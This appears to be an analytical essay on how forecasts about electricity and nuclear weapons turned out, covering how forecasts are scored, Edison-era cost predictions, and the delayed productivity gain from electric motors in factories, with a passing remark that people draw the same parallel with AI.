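# Forecasts of electricity and nuclear weapons, how they turned out, and what they imply for new general-purpose technologies

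## What counts as a forecast of a technology's impact

A technology forecast is a statement about whether an invention will work, when it will arrive, who will use it or what its use will lead to. Inventors, scientists, officials and reformers made many such forecasts about electricity from the 1870s onward, and about nuclear weapons up to the 1960s. People still cite them when they argue about how far ahead anyone can predict.

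Two well-known cases seem to support opposite conclusions about whether a technology's impact can be forecast. In the 1920s a group of American reformers expected electric power to empty the big cities. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, predicted that it would reverse the growth of slums and mass factories, and Henry Ford wanted to "break up cities" in favour of villages running on water power. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, the cities stayed, and electric lifts and subways packed more people into them. A few physicists did much better with the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima, and Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he realised it could lead to a new kind of bomb.

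The common conclusion from such pairs, that enthusiasts oversold electricity while experts saw the bomb coming, needs testing against the rest of the record. Pinchot also said that electric service would one day enter the daily life of every American "from the cradle to the grave", which more or less happened, and many forecasts about nuclear weapons failed badly.

Alessandro Volta announced the battery in 1800, but large-scale electricity supply became practical only with good generators. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) trace electricity's wide industrial use to a cluster of inventions that included the dynamo of 1871 and the steam turbine generator of 1884. Thomas Edison's carbon-filament lamp burned for about 45 hours in October 1879, and his Pearl Street station began to light part of lower Manhattan on 4 September 1882. The historian Mary Ann Hellrigel, writing in the engineers'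 magazine IEEE-USA InSight, counts 169 Edison central stations across the United States and its territories by 1888. After the First World War, several governments planned to link power plants into large networks. Pinchot proposed one such scheme, Giant Power, in 1925, but Pennsylvania never built it.

The bomb came much faster. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin at the end of 1938. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who set up a Uranium Committee. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Early Atomic Science*, the committee then stalled because American scientists doubted that such weapons were feasible. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested a bomb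 in 1949, and Britain, France and China had followed by the end of 1964. India held its first test in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

### Four kinds of forecast

Most statements about a new technology combine several predictions, and each can come true or fail without the others. A feasibility forecast is about whether the technology can be made at all. A timing forecast gives the date when someone will make it or when it will reach a stated level. An adoption forecast is about how widely and how fast people will use it, or how many will have it. An effects forecast is about what that use will do to the economy, society, politics or war.

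In 1910, for example, Edison predicted that in 15 years "more electricity will be sold for electric vehicles than for light", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *The First Golden Age of Electric Car Advertising*. He was right that electric cars were feasible. They made up 28 percent of the 4,192 cars that American makers produced in 1900, and Detroit Electric, the best-known electric car maker, built 13,000 of them between 1907 and 1939, according to the IEEE History Center (2025). He was wrong about adoption and timing. Detroit Electric averaged only about 400 cars a year, and electric vehicles had almost vanished from the market by the mid-1930s, according to Open Culture's *How Thomas Edison & Henry Ford Envisioned a Low-Priced Electric Vehicle* (2022). Edison was also promoting his own patented battery for electric cars, so his forecast was partly an advertisement.

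Edison's 1912 prediction about "the housewife of the future," quoted in the Edison Papers' *Edison's Speculations on the Future*, combines adoption and effects forecasts. She would have electricity at her service, which is an adoption forecast. She would then be "a domestic engineer" instead of a drudge, and much of women's energy would go into wider fields, which are effects forecasts. The effects forecasts could fail even if a household bought every appliance Edison had in mind.

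Forecasts of a technology's effects are harder to get right because they usually assume that the technology will work and that people will adopt it. If it has an 80 percent chance of working, an 80 percent chance of being adopted if it works, and an 80 percent chance of having the predicted effect if it is adopted, the whole forecast has only a 51 percent chance of being right (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even though each step is likely.

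### What a scorer needs

To score a forecast, someone has to know when the forecaster made it, what outcome would make it true, by what deadline, and how to treat near misses. Edison's forecast about cars has a date, a quantity to measure and a deadline of 1925, fifteen years later. If a generous reader ignored that deadline, they could call Edison right once electric vehicles dominate the market, which Open Culture suggests may well happen by the mid-2030s. A scorer would also have to decide whether streetcars count as electric vehicles, since they ran on electricity too. Edison presumably meant vehicles that ran on batteries.

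Forecasters check a question for ambiguity with the clairvoyance test, which it passes if a clairvoyant who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what it meant. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) includes a question about the spread of nuclear weapons whose answer depends heavily on the wording. The question was whether a state would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with at least one verifiable test explosion. Under that rule, Israel counts as no change because it has never admitted to its arsenal.

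Old forecasts often cannot be scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for long-range forecasts he could score and found that vagueness was among the main obstacles. A 1964 forecast put a central data storage facility "with wide access" in operation between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people, and each reading gives a different decade. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check, because the data may not exist. A 1967 forecast put the American population aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. The researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

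Scoring near misses requires a rule, because the same miss can look small or large depending on what is measured. A 1980 forecast projected that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. The forecast was about 4 percent too high for total population but more than 10 percent too high for growth, which was the uncertain part. A scorer who chooses the measure after seeing the result can therefore make the same forecast look good or bad.

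### Probabilities and past cases

Forecasters rarely say how sure they are. Muehlhauser points out that this matters because a person whose predictions come true half the time has done well if they claimed 50 percent confidence, but badly if they claimed 90 percent. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time.

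The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is p but states f should expect a score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. A common alternative, the logarithmic score, is −ln(f) if the event happens. It penalizes false certainty far more harshly, and a scientist who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

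Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin flips, and forecasters can also be calibrated by giving every case the same probability, the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. The Brier score therefore also rewards the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

The set of comparable cases is called the reference class, and it can be hard to choose. In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters whether each of 21 countries would become a declared nuclear power. The countries on each list had a weapons programme, had given one up, or could plausibly start one. Over 25 years the answer was yes in 5 of 42 cases, a base rate of 12 percent. (The five cases involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists.) The researchers note that adding countries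 such as Iceland and Fiji would lower the rate. With 200 states on each list, the same five cases would give a rate of a little over 1 percent, so the choice of class can change the starting estimate almost tenfold. The difficulty is worse for very rare events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, an account of a forecasting tournament, reports that participants were unsure how to set a base rate for nuclear catastrophe.

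In 1939 Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and four years later he was running one. Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about risks to human survival, have used the story to show how poorly experts foresee new technology. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to them, points out that Fermi went on to say that by "remote" he meant ten percent. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, which looks very bad on its own. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten percent to each of ten different events should expect one of them to happen. Nine scores of 0.01 and one of 0.81 average 0.09, far better than the 0.25 of a person who always says 50 percent.

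If Fermi's forecast had been drawn at random from all his forecasts, it would be some evidence of how well calibrated he was. If the things he rated at ten percent really happened half the time, this outcome was five times as likely as it would be if he were well calibrated. But the forecast wasn't drawn at random; people remember it because the reactor worked. One reader of the reply objected that an expert who says "remote" and means ten percent misleads listeners as badly as one who is wrong. That seems right, and the physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi much the same thing on the spot, objecting that ten percent is not remote if you may die of it. But this objection is to Fermi's choice of words and has little bearing on how well he judged the odds.

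Hindsight selection is the distortion that arises when people remember forecasts because they were strikingly right or wrong. Alexander Lewyt, who made vacuum cleaners, said in 1955 that nuclear-powered ones would "probably be a reality in 10 years". The World Economic Forum's *5 times people predicted the future and got it really wrong* (2019) includes his forecast because it was absurd, and such lists leave out dull forecasts from 1955 that came roughly true.

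Accurate guesses in fiction are treated the same way as inaccurate ones. According to the SF Encyclopedia, stories about atomic weapons were commonplace in the 1920s and 1930s, and H. G. Wells had more or less described the atom bomb in 1914. In Robert Cromie's novel *The Crack of Doom* (1895), a mad scientist declares that one grain of matter holds enough energy to lift a hundred thousand tons nearly two miles. By Einstein's formula, published ten years later, a grain (0.065 grams) holds about 6 trillion joules, and the lift would take about 3 trillion. Cromie was within a factor of two, but he had no physics from which to derive the figure, and when enough novelists guess, one will come close by chance.

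One remedy is to choose the forecasters before looking at the results. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. This way the scorer doesn't choose the forecasters, though some people on the list are presumably famous because of a lucky forecast.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about a technology can change the outcome it predicts by influencing the people who build, fund or fear the technology. In September 1878 Edison told the *New York Sun* "I have it now", meaning a practical indoor electric lamp, and announced a whole system to replace gas lighting. Hellrigel calls the announcement of that system "woefully premature". Gas shares still tumbled, and within weeks investors had set up the Edison Electric Light Company to pay for the research. The lamp came a year later and the power station three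 years after that. Edison's forecast was at least partly self-fulfilling, because it raised money that helped make it true.

Forecasts can also be self-defeating. When Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, his confidence irritated Szilard into looking for a way to produce it. According to the reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, this link makes Rutherford's error less surprising. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a dismissal that provokes the discovery shows how unpredictable technology is. Both can be right, since the episode shows less about Rutherford's physics than about how hard it is to foresee the effects of one's own words.

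Warnings are especially hard to score because they can prompt people to prevent what they predict. Szilard feared what his idea could lead to and persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976) describes how a group of physicists who foresaw nuclear weapons tried in the spring of 1939 to stop colleagues from publishing on chain reactions. If such efforts had delayed the bomb by decades, a forecast that it was close would now look like a false alarm. A scorer can record that a feared event did not happen, but cannot directly observe whether it would have happened without the warning.

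### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" to growth theory in a paper that circulated in 1992 and appeared in a journal in 1995. The term refers to a technology that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Electricity is the standard example. People used it for lighting, communications, transport and machinery, and much of its value came from things they redesigned around it.

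Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, list six traits that identify a general-purpose technology, including the lack of any close substitute, and accept that membership in the category is a matter of degree. The historian Alexander Field has questioned whether the category is useful, since a felt-tipped pen is general-purpose but trivial, while the cotton gin had one purpose and large effects. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey reply that pens have many substitutes and that the theory allows a single-purpose technology to have large effects. They also observe that general-purpose technologies start out crude, often with few uses, and give the example of the electronic computer, which clearly was not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990. This makes forecasting harder, because forecasters have to make predictions early, when it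 may not yet be clear whether a technology will be general-purpose.

Nuclear weapons meet one part of the definition of a general-purpose technology, because they kept improving. The United States went from fission bombs to hydrogen bombs in under a decade. But only a handful of governments own them, they have very few uses, and other industries do not build products on them. Ding and Dafoe class them as a relatively narrow technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes steam engines, electricity and the internet among its examples, but no weapons. Power reactors use the same physics but are a separate technology, so forecasts about them need to be scored separately.

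The reformers' forecasts about electricity and Szilard's about the bomb differ in two ways that limit what comparing them can show. The social effects of electricity depended on decades of choices by factory owners, utilities and households, whereas a single government could decide to build a bomb and have it within a few years. Szilard's forecast was also about feasibility, while the reformers' were about effects. If the physicists were more accurate, that may be because a weapon is easier to foresee than a general-purpose technology, or merely because it is easier to be right about whether something can be made than about whether it will change where people live. A fairer comparison would match feasibility forecasts about electricity with feasibility forecasts about the bomb, do the same for forecasts of effects, and count the misses for both technologies.

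## The electric light and the electric home, 1878 to 1911

In the autumn of 1878, Edison announced that he could light homes with electricity. The Spectator, a London weekly, repeated a New York report that he could distribute the light everywhere for about 5 percent of the cost of gas. On 7 October, George Gouraud sent Edison a telegram from London that began "Panic in gas shares", and by the 12th many of those shares had lost 5 to 10 percent of their value. They recovered when no lamp appeared.

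The Spectator's leader writer thought Edison had probably "subdivided" the light, which meant making electric lamps mild enough for a room. The arc lamps then in use were too harsh for anything but streets and large spaces. The writer doubted that Edison could yet meet his announced price, because large-scale production and insulated wires under the streets would both be expensive, but thought it might be possible one day. The paper's news page expected the change to take at least two years. *Heroes of the Telegraph*, a later book on electrical inventors, similarly judged that Edison's announcement had proved true "in all but the question of cost".

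Some specialists went further and dismissed the electric light. W. H. Stone published an article called "The Collapse of the Electric Light" in June 1879, four months before Edison's carbon lamp burned for 45 hours. Ptak (2008), a dealer in old science books, thinks Stone was partly right, since nobody yet had a lamp that lasted. After Edison made one, several scientists called it a fake, according to SPARK Museum's *Edison's first successful electric lamp*. The trade journal The Engineer called the idea of making such a lamp for a shilling "simply preposterous". In a retrospective on January 1880, the journal defended that scepticism on the grounds that Edison soon had to replace the lamp's filament with a better one. The doubts about cost proved much more accurate than the doubts about whether the lamp could work.

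### Missed dates and a high price

In *Electrical futures past*, the historian Graeme Gooday (2005) says that Edison first displayed his light to the public at his Menlo Park laboratory on "New Year's Eve 1880", after months of excuses. That date is a year too late, because the Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement*, printed on 3 January 1880, already describes lamps burning at Menlo Park. Christopher Klein, writing for History.com, also puts the New Year's Eve display at the start of that decade. So when Edison was making excuses in 1880, people had already seen the lamp but could not yet buy a lighting system from him.

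In the summer of 1880 he told newspapers that he had removed "all the obstacles" to electric light as an economical substitute for gas. In October he admitted in the *North American Review* that the public might well wonder whether he had duped them, and promised to demonstrate the system "in all probability" within two months. Another demonstration at the laboratory might have met that promise, but paying customers in New York did not get electric light until September 1882, almost two years later.

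Gooday writes that electric light then cost so much more than gas that Edison's companies installed it only in the financial districts of New York and central London. Gooday adds that both ventures failed and had closed by 1884, but that date is wrong for New York. American Heritage reports that the New York station lit 800 lamps on its first day and nearly 13,000 within fourteen months, and it was still running when a fire stopped it in January 1890.

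British inventors were promising low prices too. The Spectator reported that St George Lane-Fox, who held lighting patents of his own, told a London audience in May 1882 that electric light would "shortly" cost about a twelfth as much as gas for the same amount of light. An electric lamp of 150 candlepower would then cost about as much as a gaslight of 12. The paper objected that nobody wanted 150 candlepower in an ordinary room, and that no one had yet made a small lamp that was proportionally cheap. William Spottiswoode, President of the Royal Society, vouched for Lane-Fox's competence, but he was also chairman of the English Edison Company.

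Six months later the engineer William Siemens gave more careful figures in a lecture, which The Spectator summarized. An electric lamp cost 20s. 10d. a year and a gas burner of equal brightness 29s., so electricity cost 72 percent as much as gas, where Lane-Fox had promised about 8 percent. The larger obstacle was the initial cost of equipment, which to light one parish would be £177,000 for electricity and £80,000 for gas. Siemens concluded that electric light would be a luxury and that gas would remain the light for general use. The Spectator added that his figures applied only to the existing ways of generating current, and his forecast eventually failed because those methods changed.

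When electric light became cheaper than gas therefore depends on which costs are included. By Siemens's annual figures, it was already cheaper in 1882. For a household that had to pay for wiring, or a town that had to pay for a power station, electric light took far longer to become cheaper, partly because gas lighting also improved. The Welsbach mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a gas flame, went on sale in the 1890s and kept gas competitive into the twentieth century. Only about half of American homes had electricity by the mid-1920s, more than 45 years after Edison's announcement.

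Edison and Lane-Fox had forecast the price of electric light, but its spread also depended on patents and trained fitters. The Spectator's *Electric Lighting* (1885) claims that perhaps a thousand houses in England still lacked the light even though their owners wanted it and hardly cared what it cost. Lighting companies blamed a law whose terms favoured the state at their expense. The article instead blames patent fees, the cost of installation and a shortage of people who knew how to do the work. William Preece, the Post Office's electrician, lit his own house for about 16s. a lamp a year, using a gas engine that he had taught his gardener to run, but most people lacked his expertise.

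One forecast from the same years was roughly right. According to a July 1882 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the enemies of the gas companies expected people to end up using gas to boil kettles and cook chops, and electricity to light the drawing room. They didn't say when this would happen.

### Scoring the electric future

In 1888 Edward Bellamy published *Looking Backward*, a novel about a peaceful, egalitarian and fully electrified America in the year 2000. It sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and engineers and journalists followed it with predictions of their own. Gooday discusses four of these later writers, and one novelist who came before Bellamy:

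- Park Benjamin, a New York inventor and writer, whose article Review of Reviews' *The Miracles of Electricity* summarized in 1890
- A. E. Kennelly, Edison's senior electrician
- William Crookes, an eminent chemist and physicist
- James Gordon, a consulting engineer
- John Macnie, whose novel *The Diothas* (1883) put an electrified world in the 96th century

Few of them set a deadline, so "right" in the table means that the thing has happened by now.

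| Forecaster | Forecast | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin, about 1890 | Electric heating and cooking | Adoption | Right |
| Benjamin | Telegraph and telephone without wires | Feasibility | Right |
| Benjamin | A plate in San Francisco photographs an event in New York | Feasibility | Right, in substance |
| Benjamin | Electric trains at 300 miles an hour | Feasibility | Reached on test tracks, not in regular service |
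| Benjamin | Tastes and smells sent by telegraph for medical diagnosis | Feasibility | Not in use |
| Benjamin | Wallpaper that lights and heats a room | Adoption | Never common |
| Kennelly, about 1890 | Electric burglar alarms, temperature control, clocks, carpet sweepers and coffee heaters | Adoption | Right |
| Kennelly | An electric train on the dining table to serve meals | Adoption | Wrong |
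| Crookes, 1892 | Wireless telegraphy "any day" | Feasibility and timing | Right, within a few years |
| Crookes | Wireless messages stay private because there are so many wavelengths | Effects | Wrong |
| Crookes | Electrical control of the weather | Feasibility (stated as an aim) | Not achieved |
| Crookes | Electricity rids crops of pests | Feasibility (stated as a question) | Not achieved on any large scale |
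| Gordon, 1892 | An end to most manual labour | Effects (conditional) | Condition never met |
| Bellamy, 1888 | Electrified homes with music on tap by 2000 | Adoption and timing | Right in rich countries |
| Bellamy | No poverty or war, and equal wages, by 2000 | Effects | Wrong |
| Macnie, 1883 | Electric homes and global telecommunication by the 96th century | Adoption and timing | Right, but thousands of years too cautious |
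| Macnie | A three-hour working day by the 96th century | Effects | Not yet, with over 7,000 years to go |

Seven of the thirteen forecasts about devices have come true, but none of the four about effects has. The numbers are small, and Gooday chose these writers because they were interesting, so the proportions are weak evidence about electrical forecasts in general.

The original articles are also more cautious than their reputation suggests. Gooday says Crookes forecast that electricity would conquer the weather and crop pests. But in *Some Possibilities of Electricity*, reprinted on the website Tesla Universe, Crookes writes that electricians "should aim" to control the weather, and asks, without answering, whether electricity could kill pests.

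Gordon's article *The Latest Electrical Discovery* predicts that manual labour will end if Nikola Tesla's experiments with high-frequency currents fulfil "the bold dreams of scientific imagination", but concedes that they may not, with the words "whether these dreams are ever fulfilled or not". A press version on Tesla Universe replaced Gordon's conditional "should" with "when it is perfected". Gordon hoped that engineers would steer the random motion of molecules in one direction and draw power from it. The second law of thermodynamics rules that out as a source of free power, so the condition could not be met.

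### Why devices were easier to foresee

Most of the successful device forecasts extended something that already worked. When Benjamin predicted that photographs would be sent by telegraph, people had already sent facsimiles of handwriting that way, as the Review of Reviews pointed out. By 1900 they were telegraphing photographs over short distances, according to the Ladies' Home Journal (1900). Kennelly's appliances were even easier to predict. An 1890 newspaper review, reprinted in Cabinet for the Curious' *Electricity in Daily Life*, describes his chapter as an account of electrically controlled household appliances, so it probably included some that already existed.

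Crookes had good evidence for wireless. Some years earlier he had helped with experiments that sent messages from one part of a house to another without a connecting wire. He also listed what was still missing: a simpler way to generate waves of a chosen length, a receiver that responded to some wavelengths and ignored the rest, and a way to aim the beam. By 1900 J. J. Fahie had published a history of wireless telegraphy. Crookes had no working experiment for controlling the weather, and nearly everything needed to do it was still missing.

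He was much worse at foreseeing how people would use wireless. He imagined two friends agreeing on a wavelength and exchanging Morse code, and he thought no eavesdropper would bother to search through millions of wavelengths. Eavesdroppers did search, and his account does not mention broadcasting to a mass audience. Gooday finds that people also failed to foresee how earlier inventions would be used. Few people expected the telephone to be used mainly for conversation, and the phonograph's makers intended it for office dictation. A table of forecasts leaves out such uses because nobody forecast them.

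Working devices could also mislead forecasters. Marvin (1988), in *When Old Technologies Were New*, describes a widespread belief that electric light would become a mass medium, with news and advertisements projected onto the clouds. A General Electric engineer flashed Morse code into the sky from Mount Washington, and people read it 85 miles away in Portland. The New York *World* mounted a 1.5-million-candlepower projector on its roof. But cloud advertising never became a normal way to reach people.

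Forecasts of electricity's social effects were harder to fulfill than forecasts of devices. A device forecast with no deadline has had more than 130 years to come true, and one working example is enough to show that the device can be made. A forecast that poverty will end comes true only if poverty ends everywhere. The equality Bellamy described also required nationalized industries and equal pay, and Gooday notes that Bellamy never made clear whether electricity would cause these reforms or the reforms would spread electricity.

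### Forecasts that sold equipment

Many of these forecasters had a commercial interest in electricity. Lane-Fox had patents, Kennelly worked for Edison, and Gordon was looking for clients. The American electric companies' trade association was still promoting electricity in 1912, when it published a book that offered affluent households "a tireless electric servant-of-all-work", as quoted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Electric Appliances for the 1912 Home*. Marvin calls the profession's habit "boosterism". But a commercial interest did not always produce an optimistic forecast. Siemens's family firm made electrical equipment, and he still predicted that electric light would remain a luxury.

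Gooday argues that engineers wrote this way, borrowing the methods of novelists, to make customers want an electric future, and so helped to bring it about. He therefore objects to grading the forecasts, since "history is not in the business of awarding points for clairvoyance". A historian who wants to know why engineers wrote like novelists can reasonably decline to grade them, but anyone who cites the forecasts as evidence about foresight has to, and Gooday does so himself when he calls Edison's predictions premature. His argument matters more for interpreting the grades, because an advertisement may not state what its author believes, so a false one is weak evidence that the author's judgement was poor.

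There is little evidence that forecasts created demand among householders. *The Diothas* came out just before the electrical industry's slump of 1884 to 1888 and did no better than the industry. The many predictions published after 1888 came when the technology and the market were already improving, so they may have been a result of the boom as much as a cause. In 1885 *The Spectator* reported that the public increasingly wanted electric light, but that high costs and a lack of know-how held it back. The effect on investors is clearer. According to Klein, shares in Edison's company with a face value of $100 were selling for $4,500 around the time of the Menlo Park display.

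Engineers who speculated too freely could also lose credibility. In 1891 *The Spectator* complained about scientific authorities who built "a bewildering fabric of conjectural possibilities" on half-understood discoveries. The journalist William Stead mocked Crookes's ideas about the weather, and Crookes avoided such speculation afterwards.

Hugo Gernsback, an American radio engineer, started the magazine *Modern Electrics* in 1908 to promote his company's radio kits. In 1911 it ran his story about the gadgets of the year 2660. The story described so many gadgets that some were bound to be right, and admirers credit him with predicting radar, tape recorders, loudspeakers and microfilm. Gooday calls this work "the very paradigm of self fulfilling prophecy", because it reputedly inspired young engineers to build such things. Some of them may well have read Gernsback, but engineers also had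 other reasons to build devices such as loudspeakers.

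## Electric motors in factories and the delayed gain in productivity

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, the year after Edison opened his Pearl Street station. By 1920 motors supplied most of the power for factory machines. The engineers who sold and installed them at first promised cheaper power, then found that motors also let factories produce more. National figures show no large gain in productivity until the 1920s, and economists still disagree about how much of that gain came from electricity.

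### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) uses engineering journals of the period to reconstruct the change. A typical steam-powered factory had one engine, which turned an iron or steel shaft about three inches thick. This line shaft hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried its motion to shorter countershafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts to other floors passed through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fires spread. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were working, and estimates of the share of the engine's power needed to turn them ranged from a third to three-quarters.

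Manufacturers put the first large electric motors where the engines had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. The motors were attractive because wires could bring cheap power from a dam upriver.

Manufacturers next adopted group drive, in which they divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way by early 1892. A manager could stop one workshop without stopping the others, and the shafts no longer had to line up with a central engine. In 1897 a company in Connecticut built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been very awkward to drive by belt.

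With unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the line shafts disappeared. Manufacturers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and could run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. Buildings could be lighter because they no longer held up heavy shafting. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that unit drive suited single-storey factories, where materials could move in a line.

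These changes mattered far more than the fuel savings. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1 percent of total cost. Moving materials was much more expensive. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites a 1934 estimate that it took over 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. A better layout could save some of that labour and keep the machines in use more of the time.

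### What the engineers expected

In the early 1890s, the usual argument for electric motors was that they provided cheaper power. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) quotes an 1891 lecture in which Louis Bell calculated that a workshop could buy five horsepower of electricity for the daily wage of the man it would need to tend a small steam engine. Large steam engines were much more efficient than small ones, so a big factory was usually better off keeping its engine unless it could get cheap power from a distance.

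H. C. Spaulding, a mechanical engineer, went further in the same year. He urged manufacturers to carry power around the factory by wire, mainly because long shafts wasted so much of it. He said a printing house could already run without any shafts or belts, and the Government Printing Office proved him right within a few years.

By 1895 some engineers no longer cared much about fuel. Oberlin Smith told the American Institute of Electrical Engineers that the power motors used was "a point of very little importance" beside their other advantages. Devine presents this as a view of the early twentieth century, but his footnote dates it to 1895. The proceedings of the same meeting include a Rhode Island cotton company's report that motors had raised its production by more than 25 percent. C. E. Emery called it an "extreme view" that every tool should have its own motor, because a motor that drives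 one machine must be big enough for that machine's heaviest work, whereas machines in a group rarely all need full power at once. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive.

The salesmen also changed their argument. In 1901 an engineer at Crocker-Wheeler, which sold motors, recalled that the company had promised customers savings of 20 to 60 percent on their coal bills, and that they had then found other, indirect savings. S. M. Vauclain of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University said that in the reports he had seen, output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

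The engineers expected fuel savings first and more output soon afterwards. But most of their statements about output describe results they already had, so they show quick learning more than foresight. G. S. Dunn did make a forecast in 1904, when he was "perfectly confident" that individual motors would soon drive even very small machines. He was right about adoption but too optimistic about timing. According to Devine, unit drive became the most common method only after the First World War, and an engineer at General Electric was still defending group drive for many uses in 1926. F. B. Duncan, in the same discussion as Dunn, was more perceptive about the obstacles. He said there would be no lasting advance until manufacturers completely redesigned machine tools around the motor, and a 1928 textbook still described this as only a "trend".

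Nearly all of the engineers failed to foresee how long it would take for gains in single factories to add up to a gain for industry as a whole. None of those Devine quotes put a date or a figure on it. Devine thinks the advocates of unit drive at these meetings were probably well ahead of ordinary practice. Firms that were disappointed with their motors also had less reason to come and talk about them.

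### Why the statistics showed so little

Devine gives census figures for the power that drove factory machines, along with indexes of productivity in American manufacturing:

| Year | Electric motors' share of power capacity | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
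| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by an average of 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent a year after it. The change was sudden, with growth jumping to about 5.6 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found a similar pattern in manufacturing's total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. It grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades before the 1920s and by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Motors already supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, so the surge came well after much of the equipment had been installed.

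The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous. His *Computer and Dynamo* drew a parallel with computers, which had also spread without much visible effect on productivity. People now draw the same parallel with AI. David presented a short version to the American Economic Association in 1990. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* summarizes his point that a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

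His explanation, as David and Wright restate it, is that owners had no reason to scrap factories that still worked. Until the 1920s, many owners added motors to their existing equipment and kept some of the shafting. Electricity from utilities was also expensive until real rates fell substantially between about 1914 and 1917. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36 percent in 1909 to 57 percent in 1919.

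A large gain in electrified factories can be hard to detect in total output while few factories have electrified. Suppose an electrified factory produces 30 percent more than others with the same inputs, and the electrified share of industry rises from 5 to 55 percent in 20 years. If output with no electrified factories is 1, total output rises from 1 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.015 to 1 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 1.165, which is about 15 percent, or 0.7 percent a year. The first 5 percent of factories add only 1.5 percent. Spread over the 16 years from 1883 to 1899, that is less than 0.1 percent a year, at a time when output per hour was already growing by more than 1 percent a year and fluctuating with booms and slumps. People in 1899 also didn't have the productivity indexes in the table, which come from a book that John Kendrick published in 1961.

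But the same arithmetic raises a difficulty for David's explanation. Motors' share of factory power rose from 53 to 78 percent in the 1920s. If the share of factories that had gained 30 percent rose by the same amount, output would have risen by only about 6 percent over the decade, whereas total factor productivity in manufacturing rose by 76 percent. If instead factories gained nothing from their motors until they reorganized, and all those with motors did so in the 1920s, the rise would be 23 percent, or 2.1 percent a year, compared with the actual 5.8 percent. So electricity can explain a large part of the surge only if most of the reorganization happened in the 1920s or the gain per factory was well above 30 percent.

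### How much of the 1920s surge came from electricity

Damron reports that David (1990) and Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) credited electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. Both studies used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among its likely sources.

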